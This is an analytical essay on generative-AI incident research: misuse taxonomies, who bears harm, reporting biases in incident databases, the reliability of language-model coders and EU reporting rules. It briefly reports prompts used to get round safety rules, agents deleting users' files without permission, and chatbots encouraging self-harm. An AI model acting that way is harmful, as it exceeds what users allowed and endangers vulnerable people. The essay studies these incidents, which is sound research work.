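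Li and colleagues recommend teaching the public about AI, regulating tools built for abuse, and tracing and detecting synthetic content. Education would probably have helped in many of the 23 cases of improper use. It is less promising for the 198 cases of malicious use, because a scammer already knows what a voice cloner does. Education might make the scammer's targets more suspicious, but understanding how image generators work can't protect a schoolgirl from a fake nude image.

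Detection is similarly limited because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a pornographic deepfake can still harm its subject when everyone knows it is fake. Regulating the tools would reach these cases more directly. "Nudification" services turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and every one whose software Li and colleagues could identify used an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. They suspect that most such services do, but public reports often don't name the model.

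### An earlier study of misuse

An earlier study by Google researchers, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), examined deliberate misuse in more detail. It drew on 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. It excluded accidents and malfunctions, so a lawyer misled by ChatGPT would not count.

Marchal and colleagues classified the cases by tactic, meaning what the person did with or to the AI system. In nearly nine in ten cases, people exploited a system's ordinary capabilities, for example by cloning a politician's voice. In the rest, they attacked the system itself, for example with prompts designed to get round its safety rules. Almost all of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two outside research: a tool to stop AI companies from using copyrighted material without permission, and a chatbot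 modified to produce uncensored content.

Impersonation was the most common tactic, with 56 codes, mainly for audio (28) and video (21). "Sockpuppeting", the creation of fake online personas, came next with 48 codes and relied more on text and images. Of the tactics that Marchal and colleagues recorded, 27% were used to influence public opinion, 21% to make money from products or services, and 18% to commit fraud. Few required much technical skill, though some brought in a great deal of money. In one case, scammers imitated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call, and the worker transferred $25 million.

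Marchal and colleagues also found uses that were not clearly malicious and did not break the tools' rules. For example, a Philadelphia sheriff's campaign website carried positive news stories that consultants had fabricated with AI, and activists recreated the voices of dead shooting victims to campaign for gun control. Li and colleagues' category of undisclosed or unwelcome use would cover some of these.

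Both studies rank impersonation first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent samples, because both rely on public reports. Marchal and colleagues suggest that impersonation cases may attract more media attention. Their results also reflect an early period, especially the finding that real attacks on AI systems were rare.

### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

Marchal and colleagues focused on people who misuse AI. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, covered unintentional harm as well, and AI of every kind. She derived six mechanisms from more than 200 AIID incidents that CSET had already annotated, and then checked that they fitted a new random sample of 200. Three of the mechanisms are intentional:

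- **Harm by design:** the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as a nudification app
- **AI misuse:** a user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's intentions
- **Attacks on AI systems:** an attacker exploits a weakness in the system

The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failures:** the system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output
- **Failures of human oversight:** the person supposed to catch the system's mistakes does not
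- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended but causes harm in the setting where an organisation has placed it

AI failures were the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's sample, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. Li and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because the sample also includes self-driving cars, facial recognition and other systems that produce no text or images.

Hoffmann divides what Li and colleagues call malicious use by whether the developer shared the user's intentions. The distinction matters for prevention because a ban on nudification apps targets their developers, while a chatbot company whose product scammers abuse needs better safeguards. But it is hard to apply because public reports seldom reveal which model was involved. In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. An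 incident can also involve both, as when a developer builds a nudification app on a general-purpose image model.

Failures of human oversight are particularly relevant to people's judgment. The UK required some immigrants to pass an English test, and the company that ran it used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else in their place. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, yet staff invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas.

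Hoffmann thinks automation bias and anchoring bias probably influenced the reviewers. Automation bias is the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is. Anchoring bias is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, in this case the software's.

People may also defer to a system they don't trust. NarxCare, a tool used in the United States, scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says doctors should treat the score only as information. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before they prescribe certain drugs, and in some states the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore rely heavily on the scores, and some patients in severe pain have gone without medication. Hoffmann describes this as undermining doctors' agency. Teaching doctors how the software works would not remove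 the legal pressure.

Neither system is generative, but the Colorado case has the same oversight problem. Hoffmann's scheme would probably classify that case as a failure of both the AI and human oversight.

### What has changed since 2024

The newest incidents that Li and colleagues cite are from 2024. Later studies cover either AI in general or one type of incident, so they show only roughly how incidents have changed since then.

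Deepfakes have remained a large share of recorded incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) counts 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025, with almost none before 2023. Some of the increase reflects growing media attention and easier access to the tools. After adjusting for both, the study places the turning point in March 2022, a year earlier than in the raw counts. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's coding of the AIID, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those reported in 2025. Most of the incidents they cause involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

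The purposes of deepfakes may have changed since Marchal and colleagues found that the most common goal was to influence opinion. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) emphasises voice-cloning fraud and sexual images made by victims' peers. It cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material and counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) added at least seven incidents of synthetic sexual imagery involving minors at schools. In the same period, its editors described scammers who used large platforms' targeting systems to place impersonation adverts and adjusted them based on which drew responses.

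Reports of chatbots harming their users have also become more common. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a search of the OECD monitor for US incidents in which chatbots or content generators led to death, injury or psychological harm. A language model found eight such incidents for 2024 and 77 for 2025. The rise in actual harm was probably smaller, because lawsuits over suicides brought heavy press coverage and the monitor can create several entries for one story. However, the AIID shows a similar change. According to TIME, reports of AI misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents arising from people's interactions with AI rose. These included cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during conversations with a chatbot.

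Researchers have begun to add failure modes for such cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, follows Li and colleagues' approach but adds a category they did not have, "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". It covers systems that invite too much trust or present themselves as human-like companions. This is the main failure in 146 incidents, 49 of which involve psychological harm to a child.

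In the children's study, violations of contextual norms (398) outnumber malicious use (228), whereas malicious use is far more common than such violations in Li and colleagues' data. The two studies define these violations differently, so the contrast is not good evidence of a trend. For Li and colleagues, they are outputs that fail to meet users' expectations, such as gibberish, while in the children's study they are uses of a system in an unsuitable setting, such as an app for teenagers whose chatbot discusses adult topics. The children's study also assigns each incident only one failure mode and includes AI that is not generative. Its coders' agreement on failure modes was only moderate (an alpha of 0.67), and they had particular trouble separating improper from malicious use.

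A growing number of recorded incidents involve AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. Li and colleagues found only three incidents involving code, so they merged them with text. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 agent incidents, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Between those periods, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Where agents caused harm in practice, it came mostly from their own decisions. None of the 14 failure modes describes such harm well. An agent that deletes its user's files without permission would probably go under "failure to comply with contextual norms", alongside chatbots that produce gibberish.

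Researchers have also begun to use language models for the coding, since few teams could read thousands of incidents by hand. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) identified 9,001 incidents in the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD collections and had Claude Opus 5.5 assign each to one of MIT's 24 risk subdomains. They compared its labels with a human coder's on 100 incidents, and Cohen's kappa was 0.92. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement, so this is a strong result. They also checked the model against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, but that is weaker evidence because related models may make the same mistakes.

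Complaints on social media show a different mix of harms from any of the databases. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorts 575,000 posts about AI harms from an 18-month period. About 94,000 concern hallucinations and other inaccuracies, and about 51,000 concern agents and their actions. Addiction, dependency and over-reliance account for 19,100, roughly twice as many as copyright and creative labour (9,157). In Li and colleagues' data, loss of intellectual property or personality rights has 69 codes, while over-reliance and addiction together have two. One person can post the same complaint many times, and posts don't have to meet an editor's standard of evidence, but they can describe habits that formed gradually, without any single event.

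## Who is harmed: users, people who never used the system, and society

In most of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues coded, the people who suffered were not the people using the system. The team sorted everyone affected into seven categories. Three cover "interacting" stakeholders, who deal with the system directly and on purpose:

- individual end users, who act in their own interests, like Jake Moffatt asking Air Canada's chatbot about fares
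- organisational end users, such as a business or an employee using the system on its behalf
- developers and deployers, including companies that customise someone else's model

The other four cover "non-interacting" stakeholders:

- individuals beyond the end user, such as the unknowing subject of a deepfake
- organisations beyond the end user, such as a magazine that receives AI-written stories without realising it
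- communities, meaning groups that share an interest, a culture or a small area, such as visual artists
- society, meaning a large or scattered body of people and their institutions

Individuals other than end users were harmed most often, followed by society, individual end users, and finally developers and deployers. In the two largest categories of harm, autonomy harms affected individuals or organisations other than the end user in all but one case, and political and economic harms affected society in all but one case. Only reputational harms tended to affect those who interacted with the system, such as the lawyer who filed cases invented by ChatGPT.

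Hallucination was the failure that most often harmed interacting stakeholders, while each of the four non-interacting groups was most often harmed by malicious use, or by use that was undisclosed or unwelcome. Testing whether a model makes things up therefore mainly protects its users. To protect everyone else, developers would have to examine how users could harm others with the model, and Li and colleagues doubt that even this would be enough.

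One of the study's coding rules makes this result more likely. The coders kept only the two most severe harms per incident, and they judged severity partly by how many people the harm reached. They would therefore tend to drop a harm to one user before a harm to the public. About 300 of the 499 incidents have two harm codes, and some of those presumably involved a third harm that the coders left out. The rule can't explain the autonomy figures, though, because impersonation usually harms one person or company.

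### How other schemes describe the people affected

Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, studied speech generators, which produce synthetic speech and can often copy a particular person's voice. They worked from 35 incidents between 2019 and 2023 and distinguished four ways in which a system can affect someone:

- The person is the subject of the system, like an actor whose voice a company has cloned.
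- The person interacts with it, for example by listening to a synthetic voice and believing it.
- The person suffers because of it, perhaps without ever hearing it.
- The system excludes the person, for example by leaving out their way of speaking. None of the 35 incidents was of this kind, but earlier taxonomies suggested that it would occur.

The scheme then links each affected party to a responsible party. The responsible party is either a creator, who invests in training a system, or a deployer, who uses an existing system with little further training. The scheme also records whether the responsible party meant to cause harm.

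These links are useful in complicated cases. In a "swatting" attack, an anonymous caller uses a synthetic voice to report a bomb or a violent crime so that armed police will raid a school or somebody's home. The officer who takes the call interacts with the voice and believes it, while the people inside the building are harmed without hearing it. The police also share responsibility for the raid because they act on the call. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the police and the victims of the raid would be non-interacting stakeholders.

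The scheme also separates deliberate attacks from harm that arises when a company builds a product. In five of the incidents, companies trained speech models on recordings by voice actors. Years before current generative AI existed, some had signed contracts allowing unlimited use of their recordings, one of them in 2005. Li and colleagues would put such an actor in the same stakeholder category as a politician whose voice a propagandist has faked, but Hutiri and colleagues trace the actor's loss to a creator seeking profit and the politician's to a deployer who intended harm.

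The OECD's monitor also has a field for affected stakeholders, but it describes people by their place in society or the economy. The "consumers" in its Replika entry are the chatbot's users, but the same label could fit someone who lost money to a scammer's AI-generated advert. The field therefore can't show whether users or other people suffer more.

### A person deceived by a cloned voice

The attempted fraud in Kastoria, where scammers used an AI-generated voice to impersonate an elderly couple's daughter, is hard to classify under any of these schemes. If the mother had believed the voice and handed over her savings, she would have interacted with an AI system's output and based her decision on it without knowing that AI was involved.

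Under Li and colleagues' definition, the scammers are the end users, and the mother is an individual beyond the end user because she did not interact with the system intentionally. In the Chinese tax fraud, Li and Bickersteth likewise classify the tax administration as an organisation beyond the end user, even though the fake faces went directly into its own system.

The daughter would go in the same category as her mother, although they lost different things. With only two harm codes available, the coders would probably choose impersonation and financial loss. Impersonation is an autonomy harm, but here it describes the daughter's loss of control over her identity. The financial loss code would not show that the mother made her decision because of a false belief. The coders could have recorded that as "coercion or manipulation", but they rarely used that code.

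The autonomy figures include people who were impersonated but largely leave out people who made decisions because of the impersonation. Because impersonation is so common in the study, this problem could affect many incidents.

Hutiri and colleagues classify the two women differently. The daughter is the subject of the system, while the mother both interacts with it and suffers because of it. The harms she could suffer include deception, which the taxonomy defines as being tricked into a belief or an action. The scammers are deployers who intend harm. Hutiri and colleagues also hold companies that sell voice cloning without adequate safeguards partly responsible for this kind of fraud.

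This scheme is better for studying people's control over their own decisions, but it is based on little evidence. It covers one technology, and the researchers built and revised it using the same 35 incidents.

### Why two studies disagree about users

In a 2024 study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues found that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system. Li and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, and again attribute the difference to generative AI. In support, they cite Hutiri and colleagues, who found that most harms from speech generators did not affect the person interacting with the generator.

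The type of AI must explain some of the difference. Deepfakes make up a large share of generative AI incidents, and they seldom harm the person who makes them. But older kinds of AI have harmed many people who never operated them. The pedestrian killed by Uber's self-driving car was not using the car, and the patients scored by NarxCare were not using NarxCare. When facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, the police are the users. If the 639 incidents included many cases like these, and the study defined users as Li and colleagues do, it is hard to see how the vast majority of the harm could have fallen on users.

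The evidence from speech generators is also weaker than it seems. Hutiri and colleagues report that most of the specific harms in their taxonomy arise when someone "suffers due to" a system. This finding counts types of harm, so a type that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred 20 times.

The effect of an incident's date is hard to separate from the effect of the type of AI. According to MIT's timeline of AIID incidents, systems that generate video, voices or images have been involved in far more incidents since 2022 and now account for around half of those reported. The share of incidents caused intentionally also rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A collection with many incidents from before 2022 should therefore contain fewer deliberate attacks on other people. But it would also contain more of the arrests and pedestrian deaths that harm non-users by accident, so dates alone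 probably don't explain a complete reversal.

Differences in sources seem less important. Both teams used repositories of publicly reported incidents, so both depended on what the press covered. Li and colleagues included AIAAIC, which also collects controversies, and this may have added more disputes involving artists or the general public.

De Miguel Velázquez's use of language models for the coding is another possible cause, although models can do this kind of work well. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts agree with each other. However, the affected party seems harder to code than the type of risk. When Allmendinger and colleagues compared labels from two Claude models, kappa was 0.88–0.90 for the type of risk but only 0.76–0.83 for the affected party. Those are 2026 models, and the ones available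 in 2024 were probably less reliable.

Random errors would be more likely to shrink a majority than to reverse it, but a model that consistently misidentified who counts as a user could reverse it. High agreement with another model would not reveal this mistake if both made it.

The definition of a user may therefore matter as much as the type of AI. Li and colleagues count people as users only if their interaction with the system is both direct and intentional. If direct interaction were enough, users would also include the mother in Kastoria, an immigrant whose voice the English test software analysed, and a job applicant answering an automated interviewer. Many incidents would then be classified as harming users rather than non-users.

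Both studies also found that harm to autonomy was the most common type. In Li and colleagues' data, these harms almost never fell on users. But if the vast majority of incidents in the other study harmed users, many of its autonomy harms probably did too. The two teams therefore probably meant different things by "autonomy", "user", or both.

Researchers could settle the question by coding one set of incidents under both definitions. For now, the evidence supports Li and colleagues' finding that most recorded harm from generative AI falls on people who did not choose to use it. The evidence doesn't establish that generative AI reversed an earlier pattern.

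### Who benefits and who bears the risk

Li and colleagues use their finding to make a wider argument about accountability. People who choose to use a technology normally accept some of its risks along with its benefits, which gives them a reason to care whether it is safe. They argue that with generative AI, users and developers receive most of the benefits, such as higher productivity, while people who never chose to take part suffer most of the harm. In cases of malicious use, the user intends to harm someone else.

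People outside the system also have fewer ways to respond. A dissatisfied customer can cancel a subscription, but an author whose books a developer trained on may have to sue. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to look for harms to outsiders, and that an external body will probably have to reward or require such work. They compare this with data privacy, where companies profit from the data they collect while the people it describes carry most of the risk.

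Allmendinger and colleagues provide some evidence on these incentives. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have to tell investors about material risks. If harm to outsiders regularly led to lawsuits, fines or lost sales for companies, the risk should appear in their filings. The researchers matched 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after each one, and checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

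Of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 41% involved a type of risk that appeared in neither filing, compared with 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and neither filing mentioned a matching risk.

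This fits Li and colleagues' argument only loosely. The study covers all kinds of AI, and its "individuals" include both users and outsiders. It also measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what the harm costs them. Some risks to users are missing from the filings too. Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly leave out the risk that people will rely too much on their chatbots or use them unsafely.

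*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of what happened after incidents in the AIID, found that identifying the responsible party does not necessarily lead to more accountability. The response depends heavily on who built the technology, who suffered and how badly. Moffatt was a paying customer with a written record of the conversation and access to a cheap tribunal, while the target of an anonymous deepfake may have none of these advantages.

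Companies sometimes withdraw or change their systems, and Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts and the press. Facebook shut down its face recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and the self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023.

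Li and colleagues' claim about benefits is the weaker half of their argument, because they counted only harms. Non-users can also benefit, for example when a lawyer who drafts faster with AI charges a client less. The seven categories also describe someone's role in a single incident rather than a fixed group of people. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake may use ChatGPT every day, and users are also part of society.

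Li and colleagues raise a more serious objection themselves, which is that some harms to users, such as weakened critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation, build up slowly and rarely become incidents. If these harms are common, users carry more of the risk than the 499 incidents suggest. That would not necessarily restore accountability, because users who don't notice their judgment getting worse have no reason to demand a safer product.

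### Age, vulnerability and other traits

Li and colleagues' codes don't record the victim's age, sex or health. The category "individuals beyond the end user" includes both a company director whose voice a fraudster has cloned and a schoolgirl whose classmates have made a fake nude of her. The girl's case would probably get a different harm code, "sexualisation", but that code doesn't show that she is a child.

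Databases tend to record a personal trait when it helps to explain the harm, as in CSET's category of differential treatment. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reports that the software company Paligo analyzed about 1,400 incidents. Race or ethnicity was the most common factor when one group suffered more than others, and appeared in 16% of all the incidents. This is a rough figure from a company outside the field, and it doesn't cover the race of victims in the other incidents, where race may have mattered without anyone reporting it.

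Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research showing that harms vary with age, race, gender and political identity. Their own codes for the affected party are much broader: an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature.

Age has received more attention than most traits. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* separates harms to children from harms to others, but it can't show whether children suffer more often than adults, because all its incidents involve children.

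Harm to workers is another gap. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined how well two incident trackers, including the OECD's, reveal risks to workers in the United States. Workers are also hard to find in Li and colleagues' data. Job loss and labour exploitation have one code each, and someone who lost work to an image generator might be recorded as an individual, as part of a community of artists, or under loss of intellectual property.

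The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker estimates how many people an incident affected, and separates those harmed from those only exposed to a risk. The initiative reports that the number of high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people rose sharply in 2024. These estimates make the category "society" less vague by indicating how many people it covers in each incident, but they don't describe who those people are.

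For harm to people's judgment, the most important thing the schemes above omit is probably the person's state at the time. Grief, urgency, loneliness and mental illness can all make someone more likely to trust a confident answer, and the first two were present in Moffatt's case. A coder would usually have to leave such circumstances in the written description, where a search by category can't find them.

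Even descriptions of the harm depend on what someone has made public. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that developers and users both report too little. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. Most details therefore come from journalists and court documents, and a victim's depression or isolation may enter the record only if the family talks to a reporter or sues.

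## What a count of incidents can and cannot show

The number of incidents in a database depends on how many people a system reaches, how often it harms them, and how many of those harms somebody records:

recorded incidents = people exposed × harms per person exposed × share of harms recorded

A count of incidents can rise for several reasons, but only the number of harms per person shows whether the technology has become more dangerous to use.

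Suppose a companion chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 10,000 of them, or 1,000 people. If 1% of those harms are recorded in a database, it gains 10 incidents. Over the next year, the company improves its safeguards and the rate of harm falls to one in 15,000, but the number of users grows to 30 million. The chatbot now harms 2,000 people, and the database gains 20 incidents. Recorded incidents have doubled even though each user's risk has fallen by a third. If press interest in a lawsuit had also doubled the share of harms recorded, the database would have gained 40 incidents from the same 2,000 harms.

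Something similar may have happened with chatbots and self-harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* examines conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and treats a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged either or failed to discourage it. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimate that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations of this kind rose from 4 million to 12 million. On these estimates, the harmful share fell from about 60% to 33%.

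These estimates rely on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which the researchers extended to every other chatbot. Allowing for rough margins of error, they estimated a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while use grew, and a 10% probability that both rose. In the remaining cases the trend was unclear. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

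### From a harm to a database entry

The share of harms recorded varies greatly by type. The same study describes the route into a public database as a series of filters whose effects multiply. If half of frauds passed each of five filters, about 3% would reach the database. If a fifth of cases of dependence passed each one, only about 0.03% would. The database would then contain about a hundred times as many frauds as cases of dependence, even if both were equally common.

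Someone has to notice a harm before it can be counted. Victims of fraud usually do, because their money is gone. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes is harder to detect, since each applicant sees only their own refusal. People whose judgment is gradually weakening find the harm especially hard to notice, because they would need that judgment to notice it.

To report an AI incident, people have to connect the harm with AI. Someone who gets a call from a cloned voice may assume that a person was imitating the voice. People also hide their use of AI at work and university, as Li and colleagues point out, so the resulting mistakes can pass for ordinary ones. When someone leaves a job after months of discussing it with a chatbot, nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise. Paeth and colleagues regard this as a basic limit on incident reporting, because showing that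 the AI caused a harm means knowing what would have happened without the AI.

An incident must also become public to be counted. Companies have little reason to publish the problems they find in testing, and governments may suppress incidents related to terrorism. Chat logs are private, and few people would tell a reporter that they can no longer make small decisions without asking a chatbot. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* examines 1,331 incidents involving children, and every account comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or other third party rather than from a child.

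Press coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, identifies two opposite biases in the AIID. As use grows, public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists may stop covering incidents that have become routine. Lawyers who cited invented cases made international news at first, but later incidents of this kind may get no coverage.

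A published story is counted only if someone adds it to the database. By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named people had sent in 84% of them. Most contributors had submitted an article they happened to come across. The editors' interests also affect which incidents are added. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million inhabitants. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

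The latest year in a chart will tend to look too low until delayed cases are added. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the database date was a median of 117 days later, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 485 days later. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates the typical delay and corrects for it, and uses Google search data to adjust for public attention.

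### The single-event rule

Editors also have to decide whether a report describes an event, which is difficult when a harm has no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and that the harm continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care. The AIID lists the scandal as one incident, but an editor could have treated each family's case as a separate incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists as unsettled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

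The number of incidents can differ enormously from the number of harms they represent. The researchers estimated that the 12 AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries that covered whole populations. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms.

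Dependence also usually goes unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives dependency and subtle persuasion as examples of harms that rarely produce a distinct event to report, and AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires the event to be "sudden". A long period of dependence is therefore most likely to enter a database when it ends in a crisis, such as a suicide attempt or a hospital admission, and then the record is mainly about the crisis. The recorded cases are probably much more severe than the typical one.

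### How coding rules change the totals

Li and colleagues recorded at most two harms per incident, a limit that matters most for rare categories. Roughly 300 incidents reached that limit. If one in ten of them had involved over-reliance as a third harm, the total for over-reliance would have been about 31 instead of one. Thirty extra codes would barely have changed the ranking of autonomy, which already had 178.

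Their worst-case rule has the opposite effect, because it adds harms that the reports do not establish. For example, the dog whose owner had it put down on a chatbot's advice may have been suffering, in which case the advice was sound. If that incident is one of the four they coded as coercion or manipulation, a quarter of the category depends on an assumption.

The coders assumed the worst about what had happened in an event, but not about harms that might build up over time. They avoided guessing whether an incident was part of something larger, such as a gradual loss of creativity or critical thinking, because generative AI was changing too quickly. This choice is defensible, but it makes the study more likely to find sudden harms than gradual ones.

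The MIT tracker has a similar limitation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that the tracker's severity scale rates individual incidents and does not capture harms that build up across many events.

### How reliable is the MIT classifier?

The tracker's classifier may agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other, but a pilot study that the MIT AI Risk Initiative published in June 2026 suggests that experts do not always agree closely. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and found only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. A classifier can therefore match the experts on severity and still be unreliable.

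Several models did at least as well as the reviewers on severity, cause and risk domain with their original instructions. They did much worse on EU risk levels, where four of the eight models agreed with the experts' consensus less than chance would predict. The team rewrote the instructions after studying these errors, and Claude Opus 4.6 then matched the reviewers. But the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for others.

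Only one of the pilot's ten incidents came from the human-computer interaction domain, which includes over-reliance and loss of agency, so the pilot provides almost no evidence of how well the classifier recognises those harms. Allmendinger and colleagues found strong agreement on 100 incidents, which is better evidence for language models in general, but they used a different model and codebook.

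Changes to the classifier can also look like changes in the world. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier *Risk Classification Overview* classed 35% of roughly 1,200 incidents as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Initiative's tracker now classes 26% of 1,600 incidents as high-risk. Both percentages amount to about 420 incidents. Since it is unlikely that almost none of the 400 additional incidents were high-risk, the new model or instructions probably moved many of the old ones to another level.

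### What the tracker finds

Malicious actors are still the largest domain in the tracker, followed by system failures. The main growth has been in subdomain 4.3, "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", whose share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to MIT. This subdomain had 193 of the 988 incidents (20%) in an older set on the AI Incident Database's website, and 329 of roughly 1,200 (27%) in the earlier tracker release. If the classifier treated both sets alike, the subdomain accounts for more than half of the incidents added between them.

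Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022. Subdomain 4.3 covers AI-assisted plagiarism and humiliating or sexual images as well as fraud, so not all of its growth is fraud. Frauds and sexual deepfakes also pass the filters more easily than most harms because they have identifiable victims and often lead to a police report.

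Over-reliance and unsafe use (5.1) and loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2) are much rarer in the record. The tracker's written summaries give no separate totals for them, but the older set of 988 provides an upper limit. The AI Incident Database lists the five largest domains in that set, and subtraction gives the total for the other two:

| Risk domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 283 | 29% |
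| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental risks, together | 40 | 4% |

Subdomains 5.1 and 5.2 make up the whole human-computer interaction domain, so together they had at most 40 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* shows no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year from 2015 to 2025, or at most 33 in total. If the two classifications are consistent, that would leave between seven and 40 incidents for human-computer interaction.

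The number has probably grown since, because incidents arising from people's interactions with AI increased in 2025. It is still likely to be small compared with the number of fraud incidents. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup, 27 involve scams and impersonation, and 11 involve chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks. Judging by their titles, at least four of those 11 are about planning or concealing violence, and only about three are about a chatbot reinforcing a delusion or obsession.

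### What the databases are good for

A database doesn't have to be representative to show that a harm occurs. One well-documented case is enough to show that chatbots can mislead customers about refunds. But the AIID accepts allegations, so how much a case proves depends on the evidence behind it. The tribunal's decision against Air Canada is much stronger evidence than an untested claim in a lawsuit.

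Incident records can also show how a harm came about, which a rate cannot do. In the Colorado case, a model made up citations and a lawyer failed to check them. A survey might have found that 5% of lawyers had submitted false citations, but not how it happened. Records can also draw attention to new kinds of harm, such as magazine editors receiving more AI-written stories than they could handle. Atherton's search preserved cases from Kosovo that the international press had mostly ignored.

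The totals can also serve as a minimum. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably understates most harms, because so many go unreported. Atherton told Booth that news coverage captures only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. But the gap between 12 database entries and an estimated 4 million conversations suggests that the minimum may be far below the true figure, which limits its usefulness.

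Trends are more reliable than totals if the biases stay the same, since a constant bias cancels out when comparing one year with the next. But for AI, press interest and the editors' priorities have both changed. The framework recommends surveys and company data, such as rates measured in chat logs, for private or gradual harms.

### Would mandatory reporting fill the gap?

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce the number that go uncounted, because a report would no longer depend on a journalist or volunteer. The European Union and California have passed such laws, but they mostly cover sudden and severe harm.

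The EU AI Act contains two duties to report "serious incidents". Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
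- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In practice, this should also delay reporting under Article 73.

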